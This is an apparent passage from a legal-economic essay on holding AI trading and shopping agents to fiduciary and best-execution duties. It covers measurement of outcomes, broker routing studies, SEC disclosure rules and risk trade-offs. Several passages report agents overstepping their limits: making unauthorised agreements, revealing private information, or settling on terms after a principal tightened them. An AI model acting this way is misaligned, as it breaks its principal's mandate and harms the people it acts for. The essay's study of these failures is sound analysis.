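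Lawmakers could also impose strict liability only for breaches of authority and judge everything else by the care the operator took. Suppose the seller sets a minimum price of $49 and the agent sells 4,000 of the shares at $48.50. The operator owes the seller the $2,000 shortfall, however careful it was. If the agent instead sells all the shares at $49.10 in the worst hour of the day, the seller must prove that the operator was careless to recover anything.

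This rule is relatively easy to apply because a court only has to compare the trades with the mandate. Operators can also do a lot to avoid liability. When Liu added a software check on binding actions to one model, the check removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, though it did not stop the model from revealing private information. The rule favours sellers who give precise instructions and gives little protection to someone who only asks for a sale at about $50. Operators may respond by asking for very broad authority, such as permission to sell at any price, so the law would need to limit how much a standard form can authorise.

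Republican senator Josh Hawley wants to make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His idea overlaps with this rule because few users would have authorised such an attack, but it would mainly protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

### Vague duties and terms of service

Critics object that fiduciary duties are too vague for software. Cheong and colleagues argue that courts can apply a duty of care to lawyers and surgeons because licensing exams, past cases and professional codes have established what competent work looks like. No such baseline exists for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models against one another but don't define acceptable conduct.

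Another problem with loyalty is that the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the agent and the user all influence what the agent does, and the user can't see most of that influence. Complete loyalty to the user could also be dangerous, because the agent would then ignore its developer's safety rules. Riedl and Desai would make an exception to loyalty only where an action breaks the law. They think a developer can breach loyalty by imposing its own idea of harmlessness at the user's expense. For example, they think an agent might well be disloyal if it refused to buy shares in a tobacco company because its developer disapproved of smoking.

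Supporters of fiduciary duties can answer that the duties are broad so that they cover what contracts leave out, and that courts make them more specific over time. Benthall and Shekman list best execution as one of these more specific duties, under loyalty. But making a duty specific can take a long time, since FINRA is still asking how to interpret its decades-old best-execution rule. The four obligations in the Stanford proposal would provide some precision sooner, though courts would still have to decide when steering "materially" undermines a user's interests.

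A more immediate obstacle is that companies' terms of service mostly place the risk on users. In April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four placed risk on users through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability, and none included a duty of loyalty. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. Robinhood's terms for agent accounts are similar.

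Greenwood thinks companies that build agents on top of these models could voluntarily accept limited duties in their contracts. Many legal software companies already agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because this helps keep the firm's communications with clients privileged. But a law firm can refuse to buy software without that promise, while a consumer usually gets a standard contract and may not read it.

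The duties in Warner's June draft would apply whatever the contract said, and a user could not give them up by clicking "I agree".

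## Whether results can be measured well enough

Fines for patterns of overcharging, reversed burdens of proof and periodic comparisons of results all require someone to work out how much a principal lost through an agent's choices. This is easiest in share trading, because public quotes show roughly what a share was worth at almost any moment of the trading day. Even there, common measures can produce very different results for the same sale, and chance affects each sale so much that a handful of sales provide little evidence of how well the agent performs.

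### Measuring one sale

Suppose the best bid for a share is $49.98 and the best offer is $50.02. The quoted spread is the 4-cent gap between them. The midpoint, $50.00, is a rough estimate of what the share is worth at that moment. The agent sends an order to sell 200 shares and gets $49.99 per share.

The price improvement over the best bid is 1 cent a share, or 25% of the quoted spread. The effective spread is twice the distance between the sale price and the midpoint, which here is 2 × ($50.00 − $49.99) = 2 cents. Doubling the distance makes it comparable with the quoted spread, because a seller who accepts the best bid gives up half of that spread. When the SEC created public reports on execution quality in 2000, it described effective spreads as the ones investors actually pay.

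The effective spread divided by the quoted spread is 0.5. This ratio is 0 for a sale at the midpoint and 1 for a sale at the best bid. It always equals one minus twice the price improvement, expressed as a fraction of the quoted spread (1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5).

These measures are calculated separately for each order, while implementation shortfall covers the whole job. It compares what the principal ended up with to what the shares were worth when the principal decided to sell. Suppose the midpoint was $50.00 at that time, and the agent sold 9,000 shares at an average of $49.85 but failed to sell the other 1,000, which closed at $49.50. The shortfall is 9,000 × $0.15 + 1,000 × $0.50 = $1,850, which is 0.37%, or 37 basis points, of the shares' original $500,000 value.

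Every small order in that sale could have earned price improvement. If the agent's own selling pushes the price down, the best bid falls too, and the next order looks good compared with that lower bid. Implementation shortfall includes the cost of this price drop and of choosing a bad hour to sell.

The measure that covers most of what an AI agent decides is also the one that luck affects most, because it includes the effects of events the agent had nothing to do with, such as a finance chief's resignation. A reviewer can remove some of this luck by subtracting the whole market's movement from the result, but no index corrects for news about one company.

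### How many sales it takes

An agent's sales might average 5 basis points worse than they should, which would cost the principal $250 on a $500,000 order. If its results vary between sales with a standard deviation of 50 basis points, chance moves the average over *n* sales by about 50/√*n* basis points (the standard error).

An investigator might accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The real gap must then be about 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%). For a gap *d* and a standard deviation *s*, the number of sales needed is roughly

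*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

For this agent, that is (2.8 × 50 / 5)² = 28² = 784 sales.

| Average gap | Cost on each $500,000 order | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | $250 | 784 |
| 10 basis points | $500 | 196 |
| 20 basis points | $1,000 | 49 |
| 40 basis points | $2,000 | 12 |

A broker can collect 784 orders in a morning, but a company whose agent makes a dozen large purchases a year would need 65 years. After one year, the company could expect to notice only a gap of about 40 basis points or more, and a gap that large would already have cost it about $24,000 on orders of this size.

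The formula also tends to underestimate how many results are needed. It assumes that each result is independent, but sixty small orders from one afternoon's sale share the same price movements and count as little more than one observation. A standard deviation of 50 basis points is low for an all-day sale, and at 100 basis points the required number of results rises to 3,136. The developer may replace the model long before that many results accumulate, and results from the old version may be of little use for judging the new one.

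Pooling customers' results solves part of this problem if the customers wanted similar things. A regulator that screened 1,000 sound agents this way would still find about 50 that looked different by chance.

A better method is to place the same order in two ways at the same moment and compare the results. Market movements affect both orders, so most of the noise cancels out. If the difference between paired results has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, 32 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 5 basis points.

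### The same order at six accounts

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, used this method to compare brokers. They used their own money to place 85,000 simultaneous market orders, worth about $16 million in total, through six accounts at five US brokers. They lost about $23,000, according to Miller (2022) in *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades*.

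The trading ran from December 2021 to June 2022. The researchers chose 128 stocks to cover a range of prices, company sizes, volatility and liquidity, and added some popular ones. They usually bought about $100 of a stock and sold it roughly half an hour later. They randomised which broker received each order first, in case going first brought a better price. The results in the table come from a 2024 presentation of the study by Schwarz and colleagues. The round-trip cost is the loss from buying and then selling, compared with trading at the midpoint both times, excluding commissions.

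| Account | Price improvement, share of quoted spread | Round-trip cost | Payment for order flow, cents a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 0.07% | 0.10 |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 0.20% | 0.18 |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | 0.23% | None |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 0.31% | 0.22 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | 0.44% | Received, amount unavailable |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | 0.46% | None |

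Payment for order flow does not explain these gaps. The two accounts without it ranked third and last on cost. Robinhood received about a tenth of a cent a share more than TD Ameritrade, while its customers got 3.4 cents a share less in price improvement. Even if Robinhood had passed the whole payment on to its customers, it would have made little difference to them.

The gaps arose because the same trading firms gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. These firms, called wholesalers, fill most small investors' orders away from the exchanges. In matched trades, TD Ameritrade's price improvement exceeded Robinhood's by 22.5% of the quoted spread, and the gap was just as large when both orders went to the same wholesaler.

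A broker would struggle to discover this through its own reviews. It sees only the prices that each wholesaler gives the broker's own customers, so it can diligently choose the best of them without learning that another broker's customers get better prices.

Wholesalers offer worse prices to brokers whose customers tend to buy just before prices rise or sell just before they fall, because the wholesaler takes the other side of those trades and loses money. Traders call these orders "toxic", although the customers may just be well informed, or many of them may be selling the same stock at once. Schwarz and colleagues found that price improvement varied with the balance of buying and selling around a trade by amounts similar to the gaps between brokers. They regard this as suggestive evidence. If thousands of customers used AI agents that reacted to news in the same way, wholesalers could come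 to treat all their orders as toxic, and a careful agent's principal would get a worse price because of how the other agents trade.

The gap between the best and worst accounts was 0.39 percentage points, or 39 cents on a $100 purchase and sale. That is small for one person, but Miller reports that the researchers estimate each basis point costs the customers of those five brokers $2.8 billion a year.

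The data also show how much the paired design mattered. Price improvement averaged 5.8 cents a share with a standard deviation of 17.3 cents, partly because the stocks varied so much. By the formula above, detecting a shortfall of 1 cent with unmatched orders would take about 2,300 of them.

### Brokers that kept sending orders to expensive firms

Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) asked in *Who Is Minding the Store?* whether brokers respond when one wholesaler gives their customers worse prices than another. They used overlapping data, extending the experiment to May 2023 and adding an account at Schwab, for a total of 150,000 trades. SEC rules entitle customers to ask where their orders went, so the researchers could trace each trade to the firm that filled it.

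Cost here means the ratio of effective to quoted spread. Within a single broker, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive wholesaler ranged from 42% to 151% of that broker's average cost. A wholesaler whose ratio was 0.10 above the broker's average in one month was typically about 0.07 above it in the next, so past results were a good guide to future ones.

Four of the brokers (E*Trade, Fidelity, Schwab and TD Ameritrade) gave each wholesaler a roughly fixed share of all their orders, which hardly changed in response to past prices. Among the four largest wholesalers, these brokers tended to send more orders to the more expensive ones. At Fidelity, for example, Citadel was on average the most expensive of the four for these trades and received about 40% of them. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers chose a wholesaler stock by stock and sent more orders to the cheaper firms.

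To estimate what the fixed slices cost, Huang and colleagues simulated sending all of each month's orders to the wholesaler that was cheapest the month before. This cut costs by 34% on average, with savings of 33% to 60% at the brokers with fixed slices and 8% to 14% at the other two.

Their explanation is that brokers find it costly to change where they send orders, and that wholesalers take advantage of this. In their model, a broker divides its orders between firms X and Y. Moving a fraction Δ of the orders costs it (*s*/2)Δ², where *s* measures how difficult switching is. If the firms charge *p*<sub>X</sub> and *p*<sub>Y</sub>, the broker moves Δ = (*p*<sub>Y</sub> − *p*<sub>X</sub>)/*s* of its orders to X. Each firm anticipates this and sets its most profitable price. If X starts with a fraction σ of the orders, and filling them costs either firm *f*, the prices are

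*p*<sub>X</sub> = *f* + *s*(1 + σ)/3 and *p*<sub>Y</sub> = *f* + *s*(2 − σ)/3

With σ = 0.7 and *s* = 0.3, X charges 0.17 above its cost and Y charges 0.13 above its own. X is more expensive, yet its share falls only from 70% to about 57%. If switching were half as difficult, both markups would halve. On this account, the large firm is expensive because the broker sends it so many orders, and customers of both firms pay more because the broker is slow to switch.

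Competition lowered trading costs for Robinhood's customers. After the trading firm Jane Street began filling Robinhood's orders in early 2022, the existing wholesalers cut their costs to customers by 14% on average.

### What this means for documented diligence

All of these brokers owed the same duty of regular and rigorous review. The experiments suggest that large, predictable differences in price can persist for years under such a duty, though they don't show that any broker breached it. A customer can't tell from outside whether a broker missed the differences or had a good reason to accept them.

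The comparison between brokers raises problems for both standards. Robinhood responded most to past prices, which is what the review is supposed to achieve, but its customers paid more than four times as much per round trip as TD Ameritrade's. TD Ameritrade used fixed slices and had the best prices in the study. An outcome standard would favour TD Ameritrade, though part of its advantage may come from having customers whose orders are cheaper to fill. A process standard would favour Robinhood despite its customers' higher costs.

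Brokers have several replies, some of which Huang and colleagues report from conversations with the industry. A broker that sent every order to one firm would be exposed if that firm's systems failed, and would weaken competition in the long run. Some wholesalers could not handle several times their current volume. Sending a few orders to an expensive firm also lets the broker keep comparing it with the others. Brokers say they give wholesalers scorecards and press the weaker ones to improve, which would not show up as a change in routing.

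The orders were also small, mostly for fewer than 100 shares, and a broker might choose its wholesalers mainly for their prices on larger orders. A test with larger orders at two brokers found the same pattern, but it covered only about 100 purchases and sales. Huang and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study by Ernst and colleagues, which used records from three unnamed brokers that included larger orders and found that those brokers did respond to past prices. However, the brokers had volunteered their data, and brokers that monitor prices well may have been more willing to share it.

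Research by Bartlett and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that wholesalers consistently give small investors better prices than exchanges do. This answers the complaint that customers would be better off elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why the same wholesaler remains a broker's most expensive option month after month.

The 34% saving is probably too high as a forecast. The simulation assumes that wholesalers would keep their prices the same whether they received all of a broker's orders or none, and Huang and colleagues concede that such extreme shifts in orders are unrealistic. Prices can change with volume, as Jane Street's did at Robinhood. When Jane Street was new and filling only a few of Robinhood's orders, its prices were so good that the measured cost was sometimes below zero. Once it was receiving almost a quarter of them, its prices were only comparable with those of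 the best other wholesalers. A principal who chooses an AI agent on its early record could likewise overestimate how well it will perform later, particularly if the operator knows which principals are checking its results.

### The new public reports

Customers now have more public data for comparing brokers. SEC Rule 605 has required exchanges and trading firms to publish monthly execution statistics since the early 2000s. Until this year, the reports did not cover retail brokers as such, and they left out orders for fewer than 100 shares, so they would have missed nearly every trade in the two experiments.

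The SEC (2024) adopted amendments to fill both gaps. It later extended the compliance deadline from December 2025 to 1 August 2026 (SEC order, Federal Register, 2026). In its *New Rule 605 Designated Participant Authorization Form* (2026), FINRA told firms to publish their first reports, covering August, before the end of September.

The amended rule, *Disclosure of order execution information* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), covers brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts that trade shares. Each must publish a detailed monthly file and a shorter summary. The summary separates stocks in the S&P 500 index of large companies from other stocks, and groups orders by type and dollar value, from under $250 to $200,000 or more. For each group it gives the average price improvement, the ratio of effective to quoted spread and the execution speed, among other figures.

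Firms must also report realised spreads, which compare the trade price with the midpoint a short time later. If a wholesaler buys at $49.99 and the midpoint is $49.95 a minute later, it has lost four cents a share measured against the midpoint. These figures help a reader judge whether a firm gave poor prices because the market tended to move against it after it filled orders, or because it kept more for itself.

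The reports still contain little information about an AI agent's decisions. If the agent sells 10,000 shares at $50 in one order, the sale falls in the top size group, which the summary's combined row excludes. If the agent splits the sale into sixty orders, each is worth about $8,300 and falls in the $5,000 to $10,000 group. Either way, the figures leave out the agent's timing.

In the text of the rule, the SEC warns that the statistics "alone" are not a reliable basis for deciding whether a broker failed to get the best terms. Its reason is that firms receive different kinds of orders from customers with different aims. Averages can even reverse a true ranking, as in this invented example, where the figures are ratios of effective to quoted spread:

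| | Wholesaler X | Wholesaler Y |
|---|---|---|
| Broker 1, easy orders | 0.20 on 100 orders | 0.25 on 900 orders |
| Broker 2, toxic orders | 0.50 on 900 orders | 0.60 on 100 orders |
| Average of all orders | 0.47 | 0.285 |

X is cheaper for both brokers but looks much more expensive overall, because it fills most of the toxic orders. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Huang and colleagues found that it complicates comparisons of real wholesalers. They recommend publishing costs for each pair of broker and wholesaler, which the amended rule does not require. The same effect could distort comparisons of AI agents. If principals give their hardest sales to the best agent, its average result may be worse than that of an agent that handles only easy ones.

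The national best bid and offer are an imperfect benchmark because they leave out quotations for less than a standard lot. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) notes that in high-priced stocks these small quotations are often the best prices available, even after a change to lot sizes in November 2025. Suppose the official best bid is $500.00 while someone else displays a bid of $500.05 for ten shares. A customer who sells ten shares at $500.02 receives 2 cents a share more than the official best bid but 3 cents less than the best displayed bid. The detailed Rule 605 files now report both comparisons.

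Repealing Rule 611 could weaken this measure further. Currently, trades at prices worse than the best quotation are rare and easy to identify. Katten's *The SEC Is Through With the Trade Through Rule* asks whether repeal would require brokers' supervisors to make more subjective judgements about which trades are acceptable.

### Purchases with no quoted price

A shopping agent has no midpoint between bid and ask prices to compare its price with. Nobody posts binding bids for a second-hand car, and two sellers of the same new laptop may offer different delivery times and warranties. Whoever judges the agent has to construct a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can easily determine whether the agent is judged to have done well.

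The simplest standard for judging a result is the principal's own limit, which Liu's negotiation test used to define disloyal deals. This standard catches very bad results but can miss smaller losses. For example, Riedl and Desai's shopping agent spent $50 less than its limit but still left its user $25 worse off.

The best offer available at the time is a fairer benchmark, but someone has to find it. A second agent with no commercial ties could search at the same moment, much as Schwarz and colleagues sent one order to six accounts. To limit the expense, an operator could run this check on one purchase in fifty and pool the results. The check would be weaker if both agents ran on the same model, since they might overlook the same seller. It also works poorly in a negotiation, because the price depends on what the agent says, and approaching the seller twice may change the outcome.

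Results from similar purchases avoid that problem but reintroduce the noise. If prices for comparable second-hand cars vary with a standard deviation of 10%, detecting an average overpayment of 2% takes (2.8 × 10 / 2)² = 196 purchases. A family's agent will never buy that many cars, though a car dealer's agent could within a few months.

Simulated markets avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide what everything is worth. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source one in which AI agents act for both consumers and businesses. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate and complete transactions. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, so researchers can measure the gains from trade. They can also study how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias, and test different ways of organising the market.

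Loss can be calculated exactly in a simulated market. Suppose a simulated customer values a repair at $300, and one business would do it properly for $200 while another would do the same job for $240. An agent that hires the more expensive business gains its principal $60 when $100 was available, a loss of $40. This calculation is not possible for a real customer, who rarely knows what a repair is worth to them in dollars and may care about things the calculation leaves out.

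Researchers also have to be careful about whose gains they count. Economists often measure welfare as the total gain to buyers and sellers together. If both businesses in the example have costs of $150, the total gain is $150 whichever one the agent hires, because the extra $40 moves from the customer to the business. A market could therefore look perfectly efficient even if buyers' agents consistently overpaid. To judge a buyer's agent by its results, researchers need to report the buyer's gain separately and compare it with the best deal that buyer could have had.

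## How price, speed and risk are weighed

Even with perfect measurements, a sale can go well in one respect and badly in another. Suppose one agent sells the 10,000 shares within a minute at $49.90 each, while another takes all day and averages $49.975. The slow agent gets $750 more, but the seller waits longer for the money and could have lost far more if bad news had arrived at noon. Nobody can rank these sales by outcome without first deciding how much money the seller would give up for speed and safety. FINRA's best-execution rule lists price and speed among the factors to compare but gives no weights.

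### A price for risk

The classic way to choose a selling schedule comes from Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. Selling quickly pushes the price down. Selling slowly costs less on average, but the seller holds the shares for longer while their price moves. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises

*E* + λ*V*

Here *E* is the expected cost of the sale and *V* is the variance of that cost (its standard deviation squared). λ (lambda) measures how much the principal dislikes risk. If λ is zero, only the expected cost matters. A principal with a higher λ will pay more to avoid uncertainty.

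Suppose selling all 10,000 shares at once costs 20 basis points of their $500,000 value, or $1,000, with almost no variance. Selling evenly over the day costs 5 basis points, or $250. If the share's daily volatility is 1.5%, the value of the whole holding has a standard deviation of $7,500 over a day. Selling evenly has a third of the variance, because the holding shrinks as the day goes on, so its standard deviation is $7,500/√3, or about $4,330.

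The two schedules tie when 1,000 = 250 + λ × 4,330², which gives a λ of about 0.00004 per dollar. Selling at once is better when λ is higher than that, and selling evenly is better when it is lower.

A compromise can beat both. Suppose the agent could also sell evenly over the first half of the day, at a cost of 8 basis points:

| Schedule | Expected cost | Standard deviation | *E* + λ*V* at λ = 0.00001 | At λ = 0.00004 | At λ = 0.0001 |
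|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $1,000 | About $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | **$1,000** |
| First half of the day | $400 | $3,062 | $494 | **$775** | $1,338 |
| Whole day | $250 | $4,330 | **$438** | $1,000 | $2,125 |

In the full model, a risk-averse seller does better still by selling fastest at the start, when the holding is largest, and then slowing down. Almgren and Chriss also prove that the schedule that is best at the opening is still best at noon, whatever the price has done since. This assumes that past price movements don't help predict future ones and that market conditions stay the same. A principal could therefore approve the whole schedule in advance. To abandon it, an agent would need a better reason than a falling price, such as a jump in volatility.

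### Choosing the weight afterwards

Each schedule in the table is the best of the three for some λ. If nobody settles λ before the sale, the operator can later pick a value that justifies whichever schedule the agent used. If the agent sold at once, the operator can say that the seller would have hated a large loss. If it sold slowly and the finance chief resigned at 2 p.m., the operator can say that the seller wanted the lowest expected cost. The principal can also pick a value afterwards to fault the agent, by claiming after a crash to have been cautious all along, or by complaining after a quiet day about a wasted $750.

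The final price can't settle which agent did better because it doesn't show the risk each one took. On a day when prices barely move, the slower agent looks better despite having taken more risk. Variance depends on the plan, so a principal who wants risk to count has to examine the plan as well as the price. An outcome standard that accounts for risk therefore needs some of the same evidence as a process standard.

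However, some plans can't be justified by any level of risk aversion. Suppose the agent does nothing until noon and then sells evenly until the close. It pays the same $400 as an agent that sells in the first half of the day, but its standard deviation is about $6,120 because it holds all the shares for half the day. Selling evenly all day would be cheaper and safer. The agent could justify the delay only if it had good reason to expect a higher price.

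A reviewer can also reject an implausible λ. In an example with a million shares, Almgren and Chriss use 0.000001, one fortieth of the value at which the first two schedules tie. At that λ, the all-day sale scores $269 and easily beats selling at once. But a seller who needs almost all of the $500,000 for a house the next day could reasonably be much more cautious, and a reviewer couldn't learn about the house from the order.

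The choice of risk measure matters too. Almgren and Chriss consider value at risk, which is the cost that a sale will stay below with a given probability, such as 95%. At that probability, it is about $1,000 for selling at once and $250 + 1.645 × $4,330, or about $7,370, for selling evenly, so selling at once is much better by this measure. However, an agent that recalculates its value at risk halfway through the sale will choose a new schedule even if nothing in the market has changed. A reviewer could mistake this for a failure to follow the approved plan.

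### Settling the trade-off in the mandate

The most direct remedy is to write the weights into the mandate, so that the agent and its judge use the same ones. But few people know their own λ. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2025 study of kidney allocation, most participants favoured weighting the features of each case but could supply only relative, not precise, weights.

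The same weights can also express different trade-offs when the range of options changes. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) warns of this in its method for choosing among AI models, which rescales each criterion so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Suppose a shopping agent uses this method with equal weights for price and delivery time, and the available laptops take between one and five days to arrive. If they cost between $900 and $1,000, the agent will pay up to $25 to save a day. If they cost between $500 and $1,500, it will pay up to $250. λ avoids this problem because its units are fixed.

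A principal who can't give an exact weight could give a range. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose declaring an option the winner only if it wins under every weighting the principal allows. If the seller accepts any λ between 0.00001 and 0.00002, selling at once is wrong throughout the range, but the rule doesn't settle the choice between half a day and a whole day.

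Hard limits are easier to state. The principal caps the risk, and the agent finds the lowest expected cost under that cap. With a limit of $3,500 on the standard deviation, the agent would choose the half-day sale from the table. But the agent has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. Almgren and Chriss show that selling slightly faster than the cheapest schedule reduces the variance substantially for very little extra cost. With a loose limit of $5,000, an agent that cares only about cost would forgo that reduction.

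Limits can also change during the job. In 30% of the situations in Liu's negotiation test, the simulated principal tightened its limit partway through, and an agent that then settled on the old terms was in breach.

An all-in cost measure adds up costs in money, as total consideration does for European retail orders. It includes fees and commissions but leaves out risk. Over many sales, the gains and losses from price movements tend to cancel out, and the all-day seller comes out ahead by an average of about $750 per sale. Judging an agent by its average all-in cost therefore amounts to setting λ at zero. That may suit a fund that makes thousands of sales, but a family that sells its shares once can't rely on later sales to make up a loss.

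The principal could instead ask for separate figures on price, speed and risk, with no overall score. If one option is better on at least one of these and worse on none, the weights don't matter. Pan and colleagues examined 30,425 comparisons of AI systems that people had judged on four criteria, and found a clear winner of this kind in 78.0% of them. Allowing a limited range of weights raised the share with a clear winner to 80.5%, but 3.9% of the added verdicts contradicted the person's own overall choice, compared with 0.9% of the original ones.

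When price, speed and risk are reported separately, the reader has to judge the remaining cases and chooses the weights after seeing the results. This is acceptable in a periodic review, where the aim is to find problems, but a court hearing a claim for damages has to reach a verdict. For a single sale by an ordinary investor, a hard limit on risk is probably the most practical solution, because the seller only has to say how large a swing they could bear.

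### When pay depends on only some of the results

Any remedy the principal chooses can cover only what someone measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an agent who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks encourages more work on them but draws attention away from the others. One of their examples is the concern that teachers whose pay depends on test scores will neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

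They prove an extreme version of this for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how they divide it between tasks. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the contractor put all their effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

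The same can happen to a firm that runs a trading agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that its engineers have ten hours a month to improve the agent. Each of the first five hours spent lowering trading costs saves clients $200, and each further hour saves $50. Each of the first five hours spent protecting clients' private data is worth $300 to them, but nobody can measure this benefit. On a fixed fee, the firm has no reason to favour either task, so it can split the time equally and produce $2,500 of value. If clients add a bonus of 10% of the measured savings, the firm spends all ten hours on trading costs. It earns a $125 bonus, and the value to clients falls to $1,250.

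Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several responses besides weaker incentives. The principal can restrict what the agent does, which they describe as a substitute for rewarding performance. For example, a client could withhold private data that the trading agent doesn't need. The principal can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others.

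They find some support for the theory in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a manager with a large bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant someone else owns.

The theory assumes that tasks compete for limited effort. If better data protection also made the agent cheaper to run, a bonus for low costs would do less harm and might help. The problem still applies to the people who build and maintain the agent, because the firm has limited engineers and budget, even though software doesn't get tired as a contractor does.

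### Whether AI agents keep to a stated trade-off

When the principal doesn't state a trade-off, the agent's choices still imply one, and it varies greatly between models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels without telling them how to balance price and quality. Five models nearly always picked the hotel listed first. For 20 of the others, Kireyev could reliably estimate how much the model would pay for one more point of guest rating, on a ten-point scale, at a price of $250 a night. These estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071. Other studies, using different methods, found values for people no higher than about $61.

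The average price of the chosen rooms ranged from $247 to $393 a night on identical tasks. More capable models chose more consistently, but their choices differed from one another. Even within one family, GPT-5.4 valued a rating point at $107 and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, at $500. A principal whose agent switched to a cheaper model could therefore get a different trade-off between price and rating without asking for one.

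Weights may not be a good description of how agents choose. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. Changes in price, ratings, listing order and similar cues moved the models' choices, sometimes by 90 percentage points or more, compared with 4 to 10 points for people. When one product had better ratings, price mattered less, which suggests that the models apply rules in order of priority.

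Models also differ in their attitudes to financial risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models a standard investor questionnaire. Llama's answers fit a conservative profile, Gemini's a moderate one and GPT's a moderately aggressive one. An agent that receives no instructions about risk may therefore sell the 10,000 shares using a λ that reflects its model rather than the seller's attitude to risk.

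Instructions change these defaults, but not precisely. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that agents choosing Amazon sellers gave price less weight when told to favour fast delivery. In Kireyev's tests, asking one small model to reason before answering cut the value it placed on a rating point from $1,020 to $147.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to give six small models an exact attitude to risk. Prompts that called for caution or boldness moved the models' scores on a risk questionnaire in the intended direction. But putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't help the models follow a particular formula for valuing gambles. Further training worked much better. With the more effective of two training methods, the models chose the option that the formula implied in about 85% to 98% of new cases with two options,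 and in 71% to 94% with four.

These were small models, and the strongest current ones may do better. A developer can also apply λ with an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program calculates the schedule, and the agent only has to pass it the right number.

Newer models can follow an explicit rule about trade-offs very well. Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol compare 200 pairs of short answers, each in both orders. Each answer in a pair was better on at least one of five criteria. When the instructions said that neither answer wins if the criteria conflict, the model never picked a winner in 400 attempts. When the instructions listed the criteria without a rule for conflicts, it picked a winner 176 times, 119 of them without stating the trade-off it had assumed. An AI reviewer given only a list of best-execution factors could similarly give a confident verdict based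 on weights nobody chose.

A clear rule doesn't prevent factual mistakes, either. In another test, GPT-6.1-sol had the explicit rule when it compared longer answers for which four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted. It still declared a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts because its own ratings showed no conflict.

An agent could also try to infer the trade-off from what it knows about the principal. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a person's preferences and asked each model how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both cost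 $200, its answer to the second question should be that the first room's price would have to rise by $50.

Depending on the model, the two kinds of answer differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, and they clearly favoured opposite choices in 2% to 12.5%. The trade-off an agent attributes to its principal can therefore depend on how its developer phrased the question. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, who may also be inconsistent.

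Uncertainty about such weights can change decisions. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) used language models to generate weights for healthcare scheduling problems. Accounting for the uncertainty in those weights, instead of using their averages, changed the decision in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons and 5 of 6 emergency department comparisons.

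The agent could instead ask the principal, but many people haven't worked out what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) found that five language models were good at finding products when given a shopper's full preferences at the start, but much worse when they had to discover those preferences. It argues that agents should help users form preferences as well as ask about them. In the share sale, the agent could show the seller the expected cost and likely swing of each of the three schedules. A seller who picked the half-day sale would reveal a λ between about 0.000016 and 0.000064 without needing to know what λ is, and a later reviewer could hold the agent to that range.

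## What records show and what they leave out

A reviewer can hold an agent to a range of risk only if somebody recorded the range before the sale and kept the record. Reviewers need similar evidence for minimum prices, approval steps and bans on steering.

### Four kinds of record

Four records could exist for the sale of 10,000 shares. The mandate holds the principal's instructions, limits and priorities. The action log lists what the agent did, including its inputs, tool calls, orders and approvals. A third lists the options the agent considered and rejected. The reasoning trace is the text the model wrote while working out what to do.

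| Record | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sell 10,000 shares today, at no less than $49 | Did the agent have permission? |
| Action log | 11:01, sold 200 shares at $49.98 | What did the agent do, and when? |
| Rejected options | 11:00, another venue showed a bid of $50.05 for 200 shares | Did the agent pass up something better? |
| Reasoning trace | "That venue failed to fill the last two orders" | What reason did the model give? |

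In this example, a reviewer would find nothing wrong in the mandate and the action log, because $49.98 is well above the limit. The rejected bid shows that the seller may have lost 7 cents a share, or $14. The trace contains an excuse, which the reviewer can check by looking for the two failed orders in the action log.

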